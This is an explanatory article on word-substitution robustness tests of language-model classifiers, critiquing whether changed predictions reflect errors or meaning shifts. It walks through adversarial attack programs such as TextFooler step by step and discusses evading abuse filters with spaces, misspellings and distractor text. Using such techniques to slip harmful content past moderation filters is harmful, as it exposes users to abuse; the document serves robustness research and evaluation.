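# Word-substitution tests of language models: does a changed prediction show a weakness or a change in meaning?

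## How a word-substitution test works and what it takes for granted

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Developers use such models for tasks like answering questions or sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A word-substitution test checks whether a model's output stays the same when the tester replaces a few words in a text with words of similar meaning. The tester runs the model on both versions and counts an error if, for example, the model classifies "a great film" as positive and "a superb film" as negative.

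Word-substitution tests are attractive because they avoid the work of labelling. Ordinary testing needs a label for every text, meaning the correct answer on the task, and people have to write those labels by hand. Software engineers had long faced a similar problem with programs whose correct output nobody knew in advance. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way around it, which they called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates the method with squaring. A tester can know that a number and its negative must have the same square without knowing what that square is. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) writes such a rule as an implication. If a certain relation holds between two inputs, then a certain relation must hold between their outputs. In a substitution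 test, the input relation is that the second text is the first with some words swapped for synonyms, and the output relation is that the answers are the same, so testers can apply one rule to any number of texts.

Cho and colleagues point out, though, that the two cases differ. A program can turn a number into its exact negative, but language has no operation that turns a sentence into an exact equivalent, so for sentences the rule is closer to a guideline.

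### The argument inside the test

Written out in full, the test is a short argument:

1. The original text has label *y*.
2. The edit preserves the label, so the edited text has label *y* too.
3. The model predicted *y* for the original text and something else, *z*, for the edited text.
4. Therefore the model is wrong about the edited text.

The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the edited text still has label *y*, which nobody has checked. The original label comes from a dataset, and the tester can observe both predictions. But the tester's program produced the edited text and copied the label from the original, and no annotator has read the new text. If the copied label is wrong, the model's new prediction may well be right. In that case, the tester has recorded a false alarm, counting a correct prediction as an error.

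Word-substitution tests often rely on a similarity score instead of checking whether the edited text still has the same label. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced the substitution program TextFooler, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) formally define a successful edit as one that changes the prediction while keeping the similarity of the original and edited texts above a threshold. The definition does not include the edited text's label, although they had people label a sample afterwards.

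Many testers also run the test on unlabelled text, but they learn less from it. If two texts share a correct answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one is wrong, but the tester cannot tell which. An unchanged answer also proves little, since the model can give the same wrong answer to both texts. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on labelled datasets, and in roughly 27% of them the model passed although its answer to the original text was incorrect.

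Tran (2026), in *perturber*, had an AI judge compare texts before and after edits that are supposed to preserve meaning. The judge found the same meaning every time for changes of layout and punctuation style, but 74% of the time for word-level edits, which included synonyms, typos and dropped words. Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of their reported failures by hand and judged 62% of them to be real errors. The most common cause of a false alarm was the edit itself. Both studies' edits went beyond synonyms, and Cho and colleagues' models are now old, so neither figure is an error rate for substitution tests in general. But a bad edit misleads the tester whichever model is being tested.

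### Four readings of a changed prediction

A changed prediction can mean that the model made a mistake. It can also mean that the correct answer changed, that the correct answer was already unclear, or that the model's output varies from run to run.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, print a pair of film reviews in which the model plainly erred. The original reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The edited text has "films" in place of "film". BERT, an early language model that they had trained to classify reviews, went from negative to positive. The meaning has shifted slightly, since one film has become several, and the new sentence is a little odd. But the reviewer still advises people to stay away from the cinema and buy the music. No reader would take that for praise, so the label survived the edit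 and the second prediction is wrong. (The caption to the pair gives the predictions in the opposite order. If the caption is correct, BERT misread the original and the edit happened to put it right, which is still an error.)

Another pair from the same work would look the same in a table of results, but here the substitutions change the review's meaning. The original review says that Mick Jagger, Tom Stoppard and the director Michael Apted "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction went from positive to negative. Replacing "riveting" with "baffling" turns praise into a complaint, as does replacing "romantic" with "sappy", and "motorbike" makes the ending nonsensical. Someone who saw only the edited sentence would probably call it negative, as BERT did. Counting this as a weakness penalises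 the model for responding to a change in meaning.

Sometimes a text has more than one acceptable answer even before any word is replaced. Cho and colleagues asked models to name the relation between two people or things in a text. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that switches between those answers has not made a mistake. Similarly, a film review that praises the acting but criticizes the script may be labeled "positive" only because the annotator had to choose one of two labels. In such cases the argument's first premise does not hold, and choosing better synonyms would not fix it.

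Variation from run to run is unrelated to the words. Testers can estimate it by running the unchanged text several times, as Yang, Levy and colleagues do in *Compared to What?* (2026).

Even when the model did err, the test does not show why. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question and left the gender alone, the answer changed in 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first gives no reason to think that the model is especially sensitive to gender. By the same reasoning, the pair with "film" and "films" shows that BERT mishandled one review, but not that it has trouble with plurals.

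### Synonyms, senses and neighbouring words

Synonyms are words that share a meaning, like "film" and "movie", and antonyms are words with opposite meanings, like "good" and "bad". Strictly speaking, both relations hold between word senses, the separate meanings that a single word can have. A program may offer "motorbike" as a replacement for "ride" because it is close to the vehicle sense of "ride", even though the reviewer meant an experience that carries a person along.

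Even synonyms that match a word's sense in context can differ in strength, and whether that matters depends on the task. Cho and colleagues note that "highest" can replace "tallest" in a question about buildings without changing the answer. But replacing "great" with "superb" in a review may raise a sentiment score, and the higher score could be correct.

Programs have no direct access to senses, so they work with substitutes. One is the word embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a word's coordinates, so that words with similar uses lie close together. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 128 numbers per word. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

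cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose, with invented coordinates, that "film" is (3, 4), "movie" is (4, 3) and "banana" is (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so the similarity of two words is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by 25. For "film" and "movie" this is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and for "film" and "banana" it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A program can then rank the whole vocabulary by similarity to "film" and keep the top few words as the candidate set, the list of permitted replacements. This method can select words that are used similarly but differ in meaning. "Good" and "bad", for example, appear in much the same sentences, so they can have similar coordinates.

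A program can also find substitutes with a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. The program deletes a word and collects the model's predictions for the gap. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I really {mask} the flight", for which the model RoBERTa produced "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". All four verbs suit the context, but "regret" makes the sentence negative, while the other three make it positive.

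### From images to sentences

The practice of copying the original label to the altered input comes from image recognition, where it does little harm. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered photographs by amounts too small to see and got a network to classify the results as ostriches. They worked on the stated premise that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got a network to misclassify a photograph with a change about as large as the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits with far larger changes, though people could still read the digits easily, and they described the labelling as a heuristic that "copies labels from nearby points".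 Papernot and colleagues applied the method to film reviews without checking whether the edits changed the meaning. By changing about nine words in an average review of 71, they made their classifier wrong on every review in its training set. One edit replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, restricted the replacements to near-synonyms because in text "all changes are perceptible" and a single word can drastically alter the meaning. A tester can defend the copied label on a photograph by saying that nobody can see the difference, but anybody can see a changed word, so the defence for text has to rest on what the new words mean.

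### Searching for the worst edit or choosing edits beforehand

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change to their images that would do the most damage, instead of adding random noise. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Far fainter changes, found by search, brought accuracy to zero.

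Adversarial examples in text also come from a search. The program of Alzantot and colleagues tries replacements, favours those that most raise the probability of the wrong answer, and continues until the prediction changes or it reaches a limit. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of correctly answered texts for which the search finds an edit that changes the prediction. Alzantot and colleagues reported 97% on film reviews. This rate describes the worst case among the permitted edits, not how often the model would fail on an ordinary rewording.

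Search also depends more heavily on the assumption that edits preserve the correct label. Suppose that one in twenty permitted edits changes the correct answer and that the model never makes a mistake. A test that applies one edit per text, chosen beforehand, will report errors on 5% of the texts. A search that can try twenty independent edits per text will find at least one answer-changing edit on 1 − 0.95²⁰ of them, or about 64%. It will stop at that edit because the prediction changes, and the tester will report an attack success rate of 64% against a perfect model. Real programs combine several swaps and filter their candidates, so the true inflation could be larger or smaller. But a search for changed predictions will tend to find answer-changing edits along with the model's mistakes, and as models improve, those edits should make up more of what it finds.

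In CheckList, a testing method introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, the tester writes an editing rule in advance, applies it to many texts and reports the share of failures. In an invariance test, the rule is supposed to preserve the label, so the prediction should stay the same. One such rule replaces words with synonyms in pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the model has to decide whether the two questions are duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa, the models of the time, failed on about 13% of the pairs. In one failure, the rule had changed "organized" to "organised" in a question about whether it is necessary to follow an organized religion. Only the spelling differs, so the changed prediction is almost certainly an error.

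In a directional test, the tester expects the answer to move in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and required that the sentiment score not rise by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 34.6% of the tweets. Antonym swaps can also serve as directional tests.

Neither kind of test needs labels for the original texts, but both depend on the tester's claim about how the edit affects the correct answer. A tester can safely claim that adding an insult does not make a tweet friendlier, since this holds for nearly any tweet. It is harder to defend the claim that a synonym leaves the correct answer unchanged, because that depends on the sentence, and a rule that holds for "organized" may fail for "ride".

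## Deciding what the edit must preserve: meaning, label or appearance

A tester who calls an edit harmless could mean that it keeps the text's meaning, that it keeps the label, or that readers would not notice the tampering. An edit that meets one of these conditions often meets the others, but not always.

Morris and colleagues describe an edit that keeps a passage's meaning but can change its correct label. The task is to sort passages into Modern and Early Modern English, and the edit replaces "why" with "wherefore". The two words are synonyms, but "wherefore" was far more common centuries ago, so the swap can move a passage from one class to the other. An edit can also change the meaning but keep the label. Changing "won" to "lost" in a newspaper report that reads "The home side won easily" reverses the reported result. The topic is still sport, so a model that sorts articles by topic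 should give the same answer for both versions.

A substitution test requires only that the edit preserve the correct label. Testers usually ask for the same meaning because that is a convenient way to keep the label, and it works in most tasks. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, states that an edit must not change the "should-be" output, a requirement that few of the works it reviewed had considered.

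Like the practice of reusing the original label after an edit, the requirement that the edit be unnoticeable comes from image recognition and is harder to apply to text. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the edited text looks almost the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. Typos are meant to meet the first standard and synonyms the second. Many researchers kept the requirement, and *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still calls imperceptibility "necessary".

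### Four constraints on an edit

Morris and colleagues sort the conditions a tester may impose into four kinds. For each kind, they show an edit to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks the condition.

| Constraint | Requirement | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
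| Overlap | Few characters change | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect an edit | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

A text can satisfy one constraint while badly failing another. Replacing "summer" with "winter" changes only four letters, so a limit on changed characters would allow it sooner than the garbled version, even though only the garbled version keeps the meaning.

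The purpose of the edited text determines which constraints matter. Morris and colleagues mention a plagiarist who wants to fool a plagiarism checker but still needs a grammatical paper. But people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered the file and do not mind as long as the content is there.

The four constraints use preserved meaning as a substitute for a preserved label. This makes the test too strict for sorting articles by topic, where an edit can change the meaning but not the label, and too lenient for dating English texts, where a synonym can change the label. An edit can also fail in more than one way. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which Morris and colleagues list as a failure of non-suspicion. But "gargantuan" matches "great" only in the sense of size, so the edit may also have removed the praise.

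### Why exact synonyms are rare

A tester could avoid most of these decisions by using only exact synonyms, if there were enough of them. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, define absolute synonyms as words that can replace each other wherever their common sense applies, with no change in truth, effect or meaning. They consider such pairs "quite rare", if they exist at all. The best candidates are technical terms and dialect variants, such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck", and even these change the style of a sentence.

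Some philosophers have argued that exact synonyms do not exist. The best-known argument is that of Goodman (1949), in *On Likeness of Meaning*, which Linsky (1967), in *Synonymity*, explains. Goodman wanted to define sameness of meaning using only words and the things they apply to. "Centaur" and "unicorn" apply to the same things, namely nothing, but a picture of a centaur is not a picture of a unicorn. He therefore required that longer expressions built from the two words also apply to the same things. No pair of words passes this test. The phrase "a centaur that is not a unicorn" counts as a centaur-description and not as a unicorn-description, and one can build such a phrase from any two words. Take this sentence:

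- The phrase "a film that is not a movie" is a film-description.

According to Goodman, the sentence is true but becomes false if "movie-description" replaces "film-description". *A reconception of meaning* disputes the proof, arguing that it amounts to using quotations as test cases, a practice Goodman himself rejected.

Replacing a quoted word with a synonym can make a true sentence false. In Linsky's example, "bachelor" has fewer than ten letters, but "unmarried man" does not. The same problem arises with titles, since Dostoevsky wrote *The Brothers Karamazov*, not *The Male Siblings Karamazov*.

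Benson Mates found a problem in sentences about belief, in a 1950 paper that Linsky also discusses. The sentence "Nobody doubts that whoever believes that groundhogs dig believes that groundhogs dig" seems true. But if the last "groundhogs" becomes "woodchucks", a single person who is unsure whether the two animals are the same can make it false. A simpler version of the problem could easily turn up in a dataset of questions, where replacing "woodchuck" with "groundhog" would turn the reasonable question "Is a groundhog a woodchuck?" into "Is a groundhog a groundhog?", which nobody would reasonably ask.

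Linsky also reports a reply from philosophers of ordinary language, who could not believe that every entry in a dictionary of synonyms was wrong. They suggested that two words can be synonymous "for certain purposes" if they are interchangeable in the contexts that matter to the discussion. This weaker kind of synonymy is enough for a substitution test, because the task determines which contexts matter. "Film" and "movie" are interchangeable for judging whether a review is favourable, but not for counting the letters in it.

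Ordinary near-synonyms cause more trouble in practice than these special contexts. Edmonds and Hirst group the differences between them into four broad kinds:

- **What the words denote.** A lie is a deliberate attempt to deceive, but a person can tell an untruth out of ignorance. Replacing "untruth" with "lie" in "The witness told an untruth" adds an accusation.
- **The speaker's attitude.** "Skinny" is disparaging, "slim" is complimentary and "thin" is neutral, though all three can describe the same person.
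- **Style.** "Inebriated" is formal and "pissed", in the British sense of drunk, is informal.
- **The surrounding words.** People face a daunting task but not a daunting job. "Many cattle died in the drought" is normal English, but cattle do not "pass away". Nadia can give the museum a Van Gogh, but she cannot "donate the museum a Van Gogh".

Whether a synonym preserves meaning depends on the surrounding words, especially in fixed expressions. "He kicked the bucket" can mean that he died, but "He kicked the pail" only means that he kicked a pail.

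A change in what a word denotes or in the attitude it expresses can easily change a label. A change of style mostly affects appearance, unless the task is about style, as with "wherefore". A substitute that fits poorly with the surrounding words usually makes the sentence awkward but still understandable, although an idiom can lose its meaning altogether.

### Safe swaps depend on the task

In sentiment classification, a tester can usually replace words that carry no opinion without changing the correct label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than", which the paper's model correctly classified as negative. When "discovered" replaced "found", the model classified the review as positive. The complaint is unchanged, so this is a real error. Replacing "film" with "book"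 would normally preserve the label too, although it changes the meaning. It is riskier to replace words that express a judgement, including those that do so only in context, such as "thin" in "a thin plot".

Topic classification tolerates much larger changes. Replacing a word with its antonym, such as "won" with "lost", often leaves the topic the same, as do most changes of strength or attitude. Replacing a word that identifies the subject is riskier, particularly in short texts. In the headline "Bank cuts rates", "cuts" can become "raises", but replacing "bank" with "shore" removes the main clue that the story is about finance.

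Entailment labels are much more sensitive to word substitutions. The model is given a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "A woman is walking her dog in the woods" entails the hypothesis "A woman is walking her dog". Changing "dog" to "animal" in the hypothesis preserves the label, because every dog is an animal. Changing it to "poodle" makes the pair neutral, because the dog might be of another breed. The reverse is true in the premise, where "poodle" preserves the label and "animal" makes the pair neutral.

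Whether a substitution preserves the label also depends on what the original label was. If the premise mentions only an animal and the hypothesis mentions a dog, the pair is neutral, and changing "dog" to "animal" in the hypothesis can turn it into entailment. A rule that more general words are safe in the hypothesis would therefore fail on this pair. Replacing a word with a near-synonym can also change the label. Edmonds and Hirst cite a usage guide that describes a forest as larger and wilder than a wood, so a strict annotator may deny that a walk in the woods entails a walk in a forest. Jia and colleagues edited only the hypothesis, as Alzantot and colleagues had done, but this does not prevent these errors. Making the same replacement in both sentences is usually safer.

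For question answering, the tester has to check the answer as well as the question. "Who gave the painting to the museum?" can become "Who donated the painting to the museum?" if the passage describes a gift. Names, numbers, titles and quoted words should generally stay as they are, and so should technical terms in exam questions, where a near-synonym may refer to something else. If an edit to the passage changes "woodchuck" to "groundhog" but the stored answer is still "woodchuck", a scoring program that accepts only the exact stored word will mark the correct answer, "groundhog", as wrong.

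### Lists of allowed words and robustness certificates

Jia and colleagues give the substitution test a precise form. For a text x with words x₁, x₂, …, x_L and label y, they write S(x, i) for the set of words allowed at position i, including the original word. The permitted edits are all the texts that a tester can make by choosing one allowed word at each position:

B(x, y) = {(x̃, y) : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i}

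Here x̃ is the edited text. The same y appears on both sides, so every edited text keeps the original label by definition. Jia and colleagues say only that they choose the allowed words so that the edited text is "likely" to be grammatical and keep its label.

The number of possible versions of a text grows quickly with the number of replaceable words. Jia and colleagues allow at most eight replacements for a word, which gives nine choices including the original. If every word in a ten-word sentence has all eight, there are 9¹⁰ = 3,486,784,401 versions. Most sentences have fewer, because many words have no permitted replacement. If four of the ten words have eight replacements and the rest have none, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 versions. Film reviews are much longer, and those in the IMDB dataset had a median of 10³¹ versions.

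Running a model on 10³¹ texts is infeasible, and a search may miss the versions on which it fails. Jia and colleagues instead compute a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the model answers correctly on every permitted version. For example, a toy model might add up a score for each word and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. In this model, "great" scores 3 and its allowed replacements "good" and "fine" score 2 and 1, while "film" scores 0 and its replacement "movie" scores −0.5. The tester does not need to try all six versions of "great film", because adding the lowest score available for each word gives the lowest possible total, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is above zero, so no permitted swap can change the answer.

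Real models are more complicated, but interval bound propagation applies similar reasoning. It starts with the range of values that the allowed words can produce at each position, then calculates the resulting range at each later stage of the network. If even the worst final value gives the correct answer, the model is certified as robust on that text. The calculated ranges may be wider than the true ones, so a model can be robust on a text without being certified.

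Jia and colleagues trained models to make these ranges narrow. Their best film-review model was certified correct under every permitted edit for 74.2% of test reviews, and it remained correct on 75.0% after a search for damaging edits. Its accuracy under the worst permitted edits must lie between those figures. The training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews to 81%, compared with 89% for the same kind of model trained normally.

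A certificate covers only the listed words, and it does not show that the list preserves the label. Suppose someone adds "terrible" to the words allowed in place of "great". A program that answers "positive" to every text will receive a certificate for "a great film", since no swap can change its answer. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the program will also call "a terrible film" positive. A model that labels both sentences correctly cannot receive the certificate, because its answer changes from positive to negative.

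Jia and colleagues found that a chain of similar words can easily lead to this kind of mistake. They considered treating all neighbouring words as equivalent, so that if A neighbours B and B neighbours C, all three belong to one class. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Alzantot and colleagues' search program could move along such a chain because it could replace a word more than once. Jia and colleagues prevented this by defining every list relative to the original text and forbidding repeated replacements.

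Swaps that each preserve a text's label can change it when made together. Suppose a review labelled "positive" reads "The acting is great but the plot is weak". Changing "great" to "good" might not change the label, and neither might changing "weak" to "poor". With both changes, an annotator could reasonably decide that the review is now negative. So a list of substitutions checked one word at a time may still produce texts with the wrong label.

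### What an attacker needs the text to do

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) defend conspicuous edits from a computer security perspective in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, arguing that real attackers have little reason to hide their changes. Someone posting abuse needs an automatic filter to accept the message and readers to understand it. Putting a space inside a word or adding "peace peace peace" at the end looks odd, but the abuse still gets through. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful content and using few attempts above making small changes or writing fluently. They acknowledge that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

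This is a good argument against requiring every edit to go unnoticed. It supports accepting ungrammatical or obviously altered text that still does what the attacker wanted, but not edits that change the relevant meaning. Suppose a film studio wants to plant praise on a website that filters out favourable reviews. If a program gets the review accepted by changing "riveting" to "baffling", the review no longer praises the film, so the attack has failed. In the tasks that Chen and colleagues study, the harmful content also determines the label, so if an edit makes an abusive message no longer abusive, the filter is right to let it through.

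Chen and colleagues' own experiment shows that word swaps often fail this requirement. Three people judged each edited text on a scale from 0 (none of the harmful content survives) to 2 (all of it does), and the results were averaged over 100 texts for each program and task. On abusive messages, TextFooler scored 0.87, while BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, scored 0.35. At most 35 of BERT-Attack's 100 texts can therefore have scored above zero, so at least 65 had lost all their abusive content. Yet its success rate was 56.8% on one abuse dataset and 40.4% on another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such rates are too high when survival of the content is taken into account.

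By contrast, their own program, which inserts spaces, misspells words and adds distracting text, scored 1.98 on abusive messages. Word swaps did better on fake reviews, where TextFooler scored 1.71, although BERT-Attack scored only 0.45. How well the security argument justifies word-substitution tests therefore depends on both the program and the task.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, also start with people evading hate-speech filters, but they conclude that up to 70% of the adversarial examples generated by attacks should be discarded because they change the meaning.

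Chen and colleagues also doubt that real attackers use synonym-swapping programs much, since these require specialist resources and often hundreds of queries to the filter. They think carefully made substitutions are better used to evaluate how models handle varied wording. In that kind of test, the tester can't appeal to an attacker's purpose and has to show that the label still fits the edited text.

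## Generating the replacement words

A program that edits thousands of texts needs a way to choose which words to replace and a source of candidate replacements. Most programs choose the words in similar ways and differ mainly in the source. TextFooler takes its candidates from word embeddings, and Jin and colleagues describe its procedure in enough detail that a reader can follow it on a single sentence.

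### TextFooler on one sentence

TextFooler only submits texts to the model and reads the predicted probabilities, so it needs no access to the model's internals. One of Jin and colleagues' examples comes from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The model, a small recurrent network, classified it correctly. Jin and colleagues print only the sentence before and after the attack, so the probabilities and rejected candidates below are invented.

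The program first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability P of the correct label falls:

importance of a word = P(with the word) − P(without the word)

The model gives the full sentence a 0.90 probability of being negative. Without "situations" this falls to 0.75, so the importance of "situations" is 0.15. If deleting a word changes the prediction, the program also adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's importance. Without "contrived", the negative probability falls to 0.45 and the positive one rises from 0.10 to 0.55, so "contrived" scores 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The program then drops very common words such as "the" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

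Next it takes the top word, "contrived", and fetches up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, ignoring any with a cosine similarity below 0.7. (These embeddings were adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.) It removes neighbours that are a different part of speech. It then tries each remaining candidate in the sentence and rejects it if a second program rates the new sentence as too dissimilar to the original.

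Two candidates pass the filters. The negative probability is 0.70 with "engineered" and 0.80 with "fabricated". Neither changes the prediction, so the program keeps "engineered", which lowers the probability more, and moves on to "estranged". None of that word's neighbours passes the filters, so the program leaves it unchanged. Replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers the probability to 0.58. For "totally", the candidates "fully" (0.47) and "utterly" (0.44) both change the prediction. The program then picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, here "fully", rather than the one with the lowest probability, and stops. If it had run out of words before the prediction changed, it would have reported a failure.

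The real edited sentence reads "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The model classified it as positive. The edit loses some of the original meaning, since "contrived" is a common complaint about plots and "engineered" is not. But the reviewer still says that the characters have nothing to do with reality, so the correct label is still negative and the model made a mistake.

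Ranking the words by importance makes the program much more effective. When Jin and colleagues had it replace the same proportion of each text but choose the words at random, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when the program targeted important words. But targeting also makes false alarms more likely. A good sentiment classifier relies on many of the same words as a human reader, such as "contrived", and loose synonyms for these words are the most likely to change the correct label.

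### WordNet, masked language models and sememes

PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words and the synonyms for each sense. As Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, PWWS pools the synonyms of all of a word's senses. It does not filter out the unsuitable ones. In a news report about a poisoned politician, PWWS changed "blood" to "lineage" in the phrase "a scientist who analyzed his blood". In another report, "A company" became "amp company", presumably because "A" can stand for "ampere". *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) describes a program that still takes synonyms from WordNet in much the same way.

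BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, use BERT to suggest replacement words. A program can either hide the original word and use BERT to fill the gap, or leave the word visible and collect BERT's other predictions for that position. Either way, the suggestions depend on the sentence, unlike those from WordNet. Chiang and Lee tried both methods on the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". With "Team" hidden, BERT's suggestions included "fund", "helicopter", "planet" and "charity". With "Team" visible, they included "crew" and "group", which are much closer in meaning, but also "weekend", "button" and "ballot".

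In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) choose replacement words using sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. The HowNet database labels each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words with sememes from a set of about 2,000. Zang and colleagues reason that two words with the same sememes should have the same meaning. Their program allows a replacement if both words are the same part of speech and at least one sense of the original has the same sememes as a sense of the replacement.

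This rule does not check which sense the writer intended. If HowNet gives "shore" the same sememes as the riverside sense of "bank", the program may put "shore" into a headline about interest rates. Zang and colleagues consider it an advantage that HowNet offers more candidates than WordNet, which has no synonyms for many proper nouns. But a name rarely has a true synonym, so the replacement will often be another name of the same kind. Swapping one city for another might not affect the sentiment of a film review, but it would change the correct answer to a geography question.

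Zang and colleagues' program also searches more widely than TextFooler. It keeps 60 edited versions of a text and, for up to 20 rounds, moves them towards the versions that have come closest to changing the prediction. In one experiment, it changed the prediction for every film review. Zang and colleagues recognise that a changed prediction is not enough, and say that changing "she" to "he" would not be a valid attack on a program that identifies gender.

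### Rewriting by a large language model

Many testers now ask a large language model to write the edited text. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, includes a prompt for five paraphrases of a text, "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". The model reads the whole sentence, so it has the information it needs to choose the right sense of a word, though it may not always do so.

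In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check synonym substitutions made by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models replaced adjectives and verbs in short scenes from a test of gender bias, producing up to five versions of each scene. The annotators accepted 76.7% of GPT-4o's versions and 62.3% of DeepSeek's. Most of the rejected versions either sounded unnatural or changed the meaning. Changes of meaning accounted for 41% of GPT-4o's failures and 53% of DeepSeek's, or roughly 9% and 20% of all their versions. In one scene, a family with young kids needed a new roommate and two friends were interested. DeepSeek's version called the kids "young offspring" and the roommate "a novel lodger", and described the friends as "fascinated".

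These percentages are not very reliable, because the annotators often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the synonym swaps it was 0.225 on GPT-4o's versions and 0.161 on DeepSeek's. One annotator accepted a change from "missed a lot of work" to "avoided a lot of work", while the other said it altered the meaning. The second was surely right, since people can miss work because they are ill. The prompt may also have contributed to some errors. Its example of a good swap changes "Chris is slim" to "Chris is skinny", which, according to Edmonds and Hirst, replaces a compliment with a disparaging word.

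Automatic checks can remove many bad rewrites. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite factual and mathematical questions, then used the same model and a second program to reject rewrites that changed the question's meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. This result is better than Chataigner and colleagues', but the annotators judged rewrites that had already passed a filter and did not have to consider whether the wording was natural.

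The number of rewrites that pass also depends on which model checks them. On one set of maths problems, an average of 8.44 rewrites per question passed the original checks. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge, 4.37 remained, compared with 7.30 when they used GPT-5 instead.

Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, collected synonyms to train language models, not to test them, but their data show how much a good replacement depends on context. For "safety" in a passage about sun safety, WordNet and two language models supplied most of the 43 candidates. Another language model judged the candidates and kept only "protection", "prevention" and "care". It rejected "security" here but accepted it in 22 of the 25 sentences collected for "safety". Its choice of "prevention" was questionable, since "sun prevention" is hardly normal English. The process found no suitable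 replacement for about a fifth of the 2.33 million word occurrences in the collection. Most of these were names, codes and specialised terms.

### How many candidates are really synonyms

Chiang and Lee used WordNet to check the replacements that older programs generate. One of their examples is "I highly recommend it", from a film review. Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet lists only "commend" as a synonym for that sense. "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms for that sense. Chiang and Lee therefore count "commend" as valid in the review and "urge" as invalid.

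They applied this standard to 4,140 news reports in which PWWS had changed a BERT classifier's prediction of the topic. A program worked out the sense of each original word from its sentence. Of the 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped, 20.2% matched the sense in context and 75.4% belonged to another sense. Most of the others were different forms of the original word, such as a noun in place of a verb. (An appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same number of swaps, which leaves the overall finding unchanged.)

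Chiang and Lee then looked at embeddings and BERT as sources. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in the same collection of news and generated 30 candidates for each word from each source. An average list contained the following:

| Type of candidate | Embeddings | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for the sense in context | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym for another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
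| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

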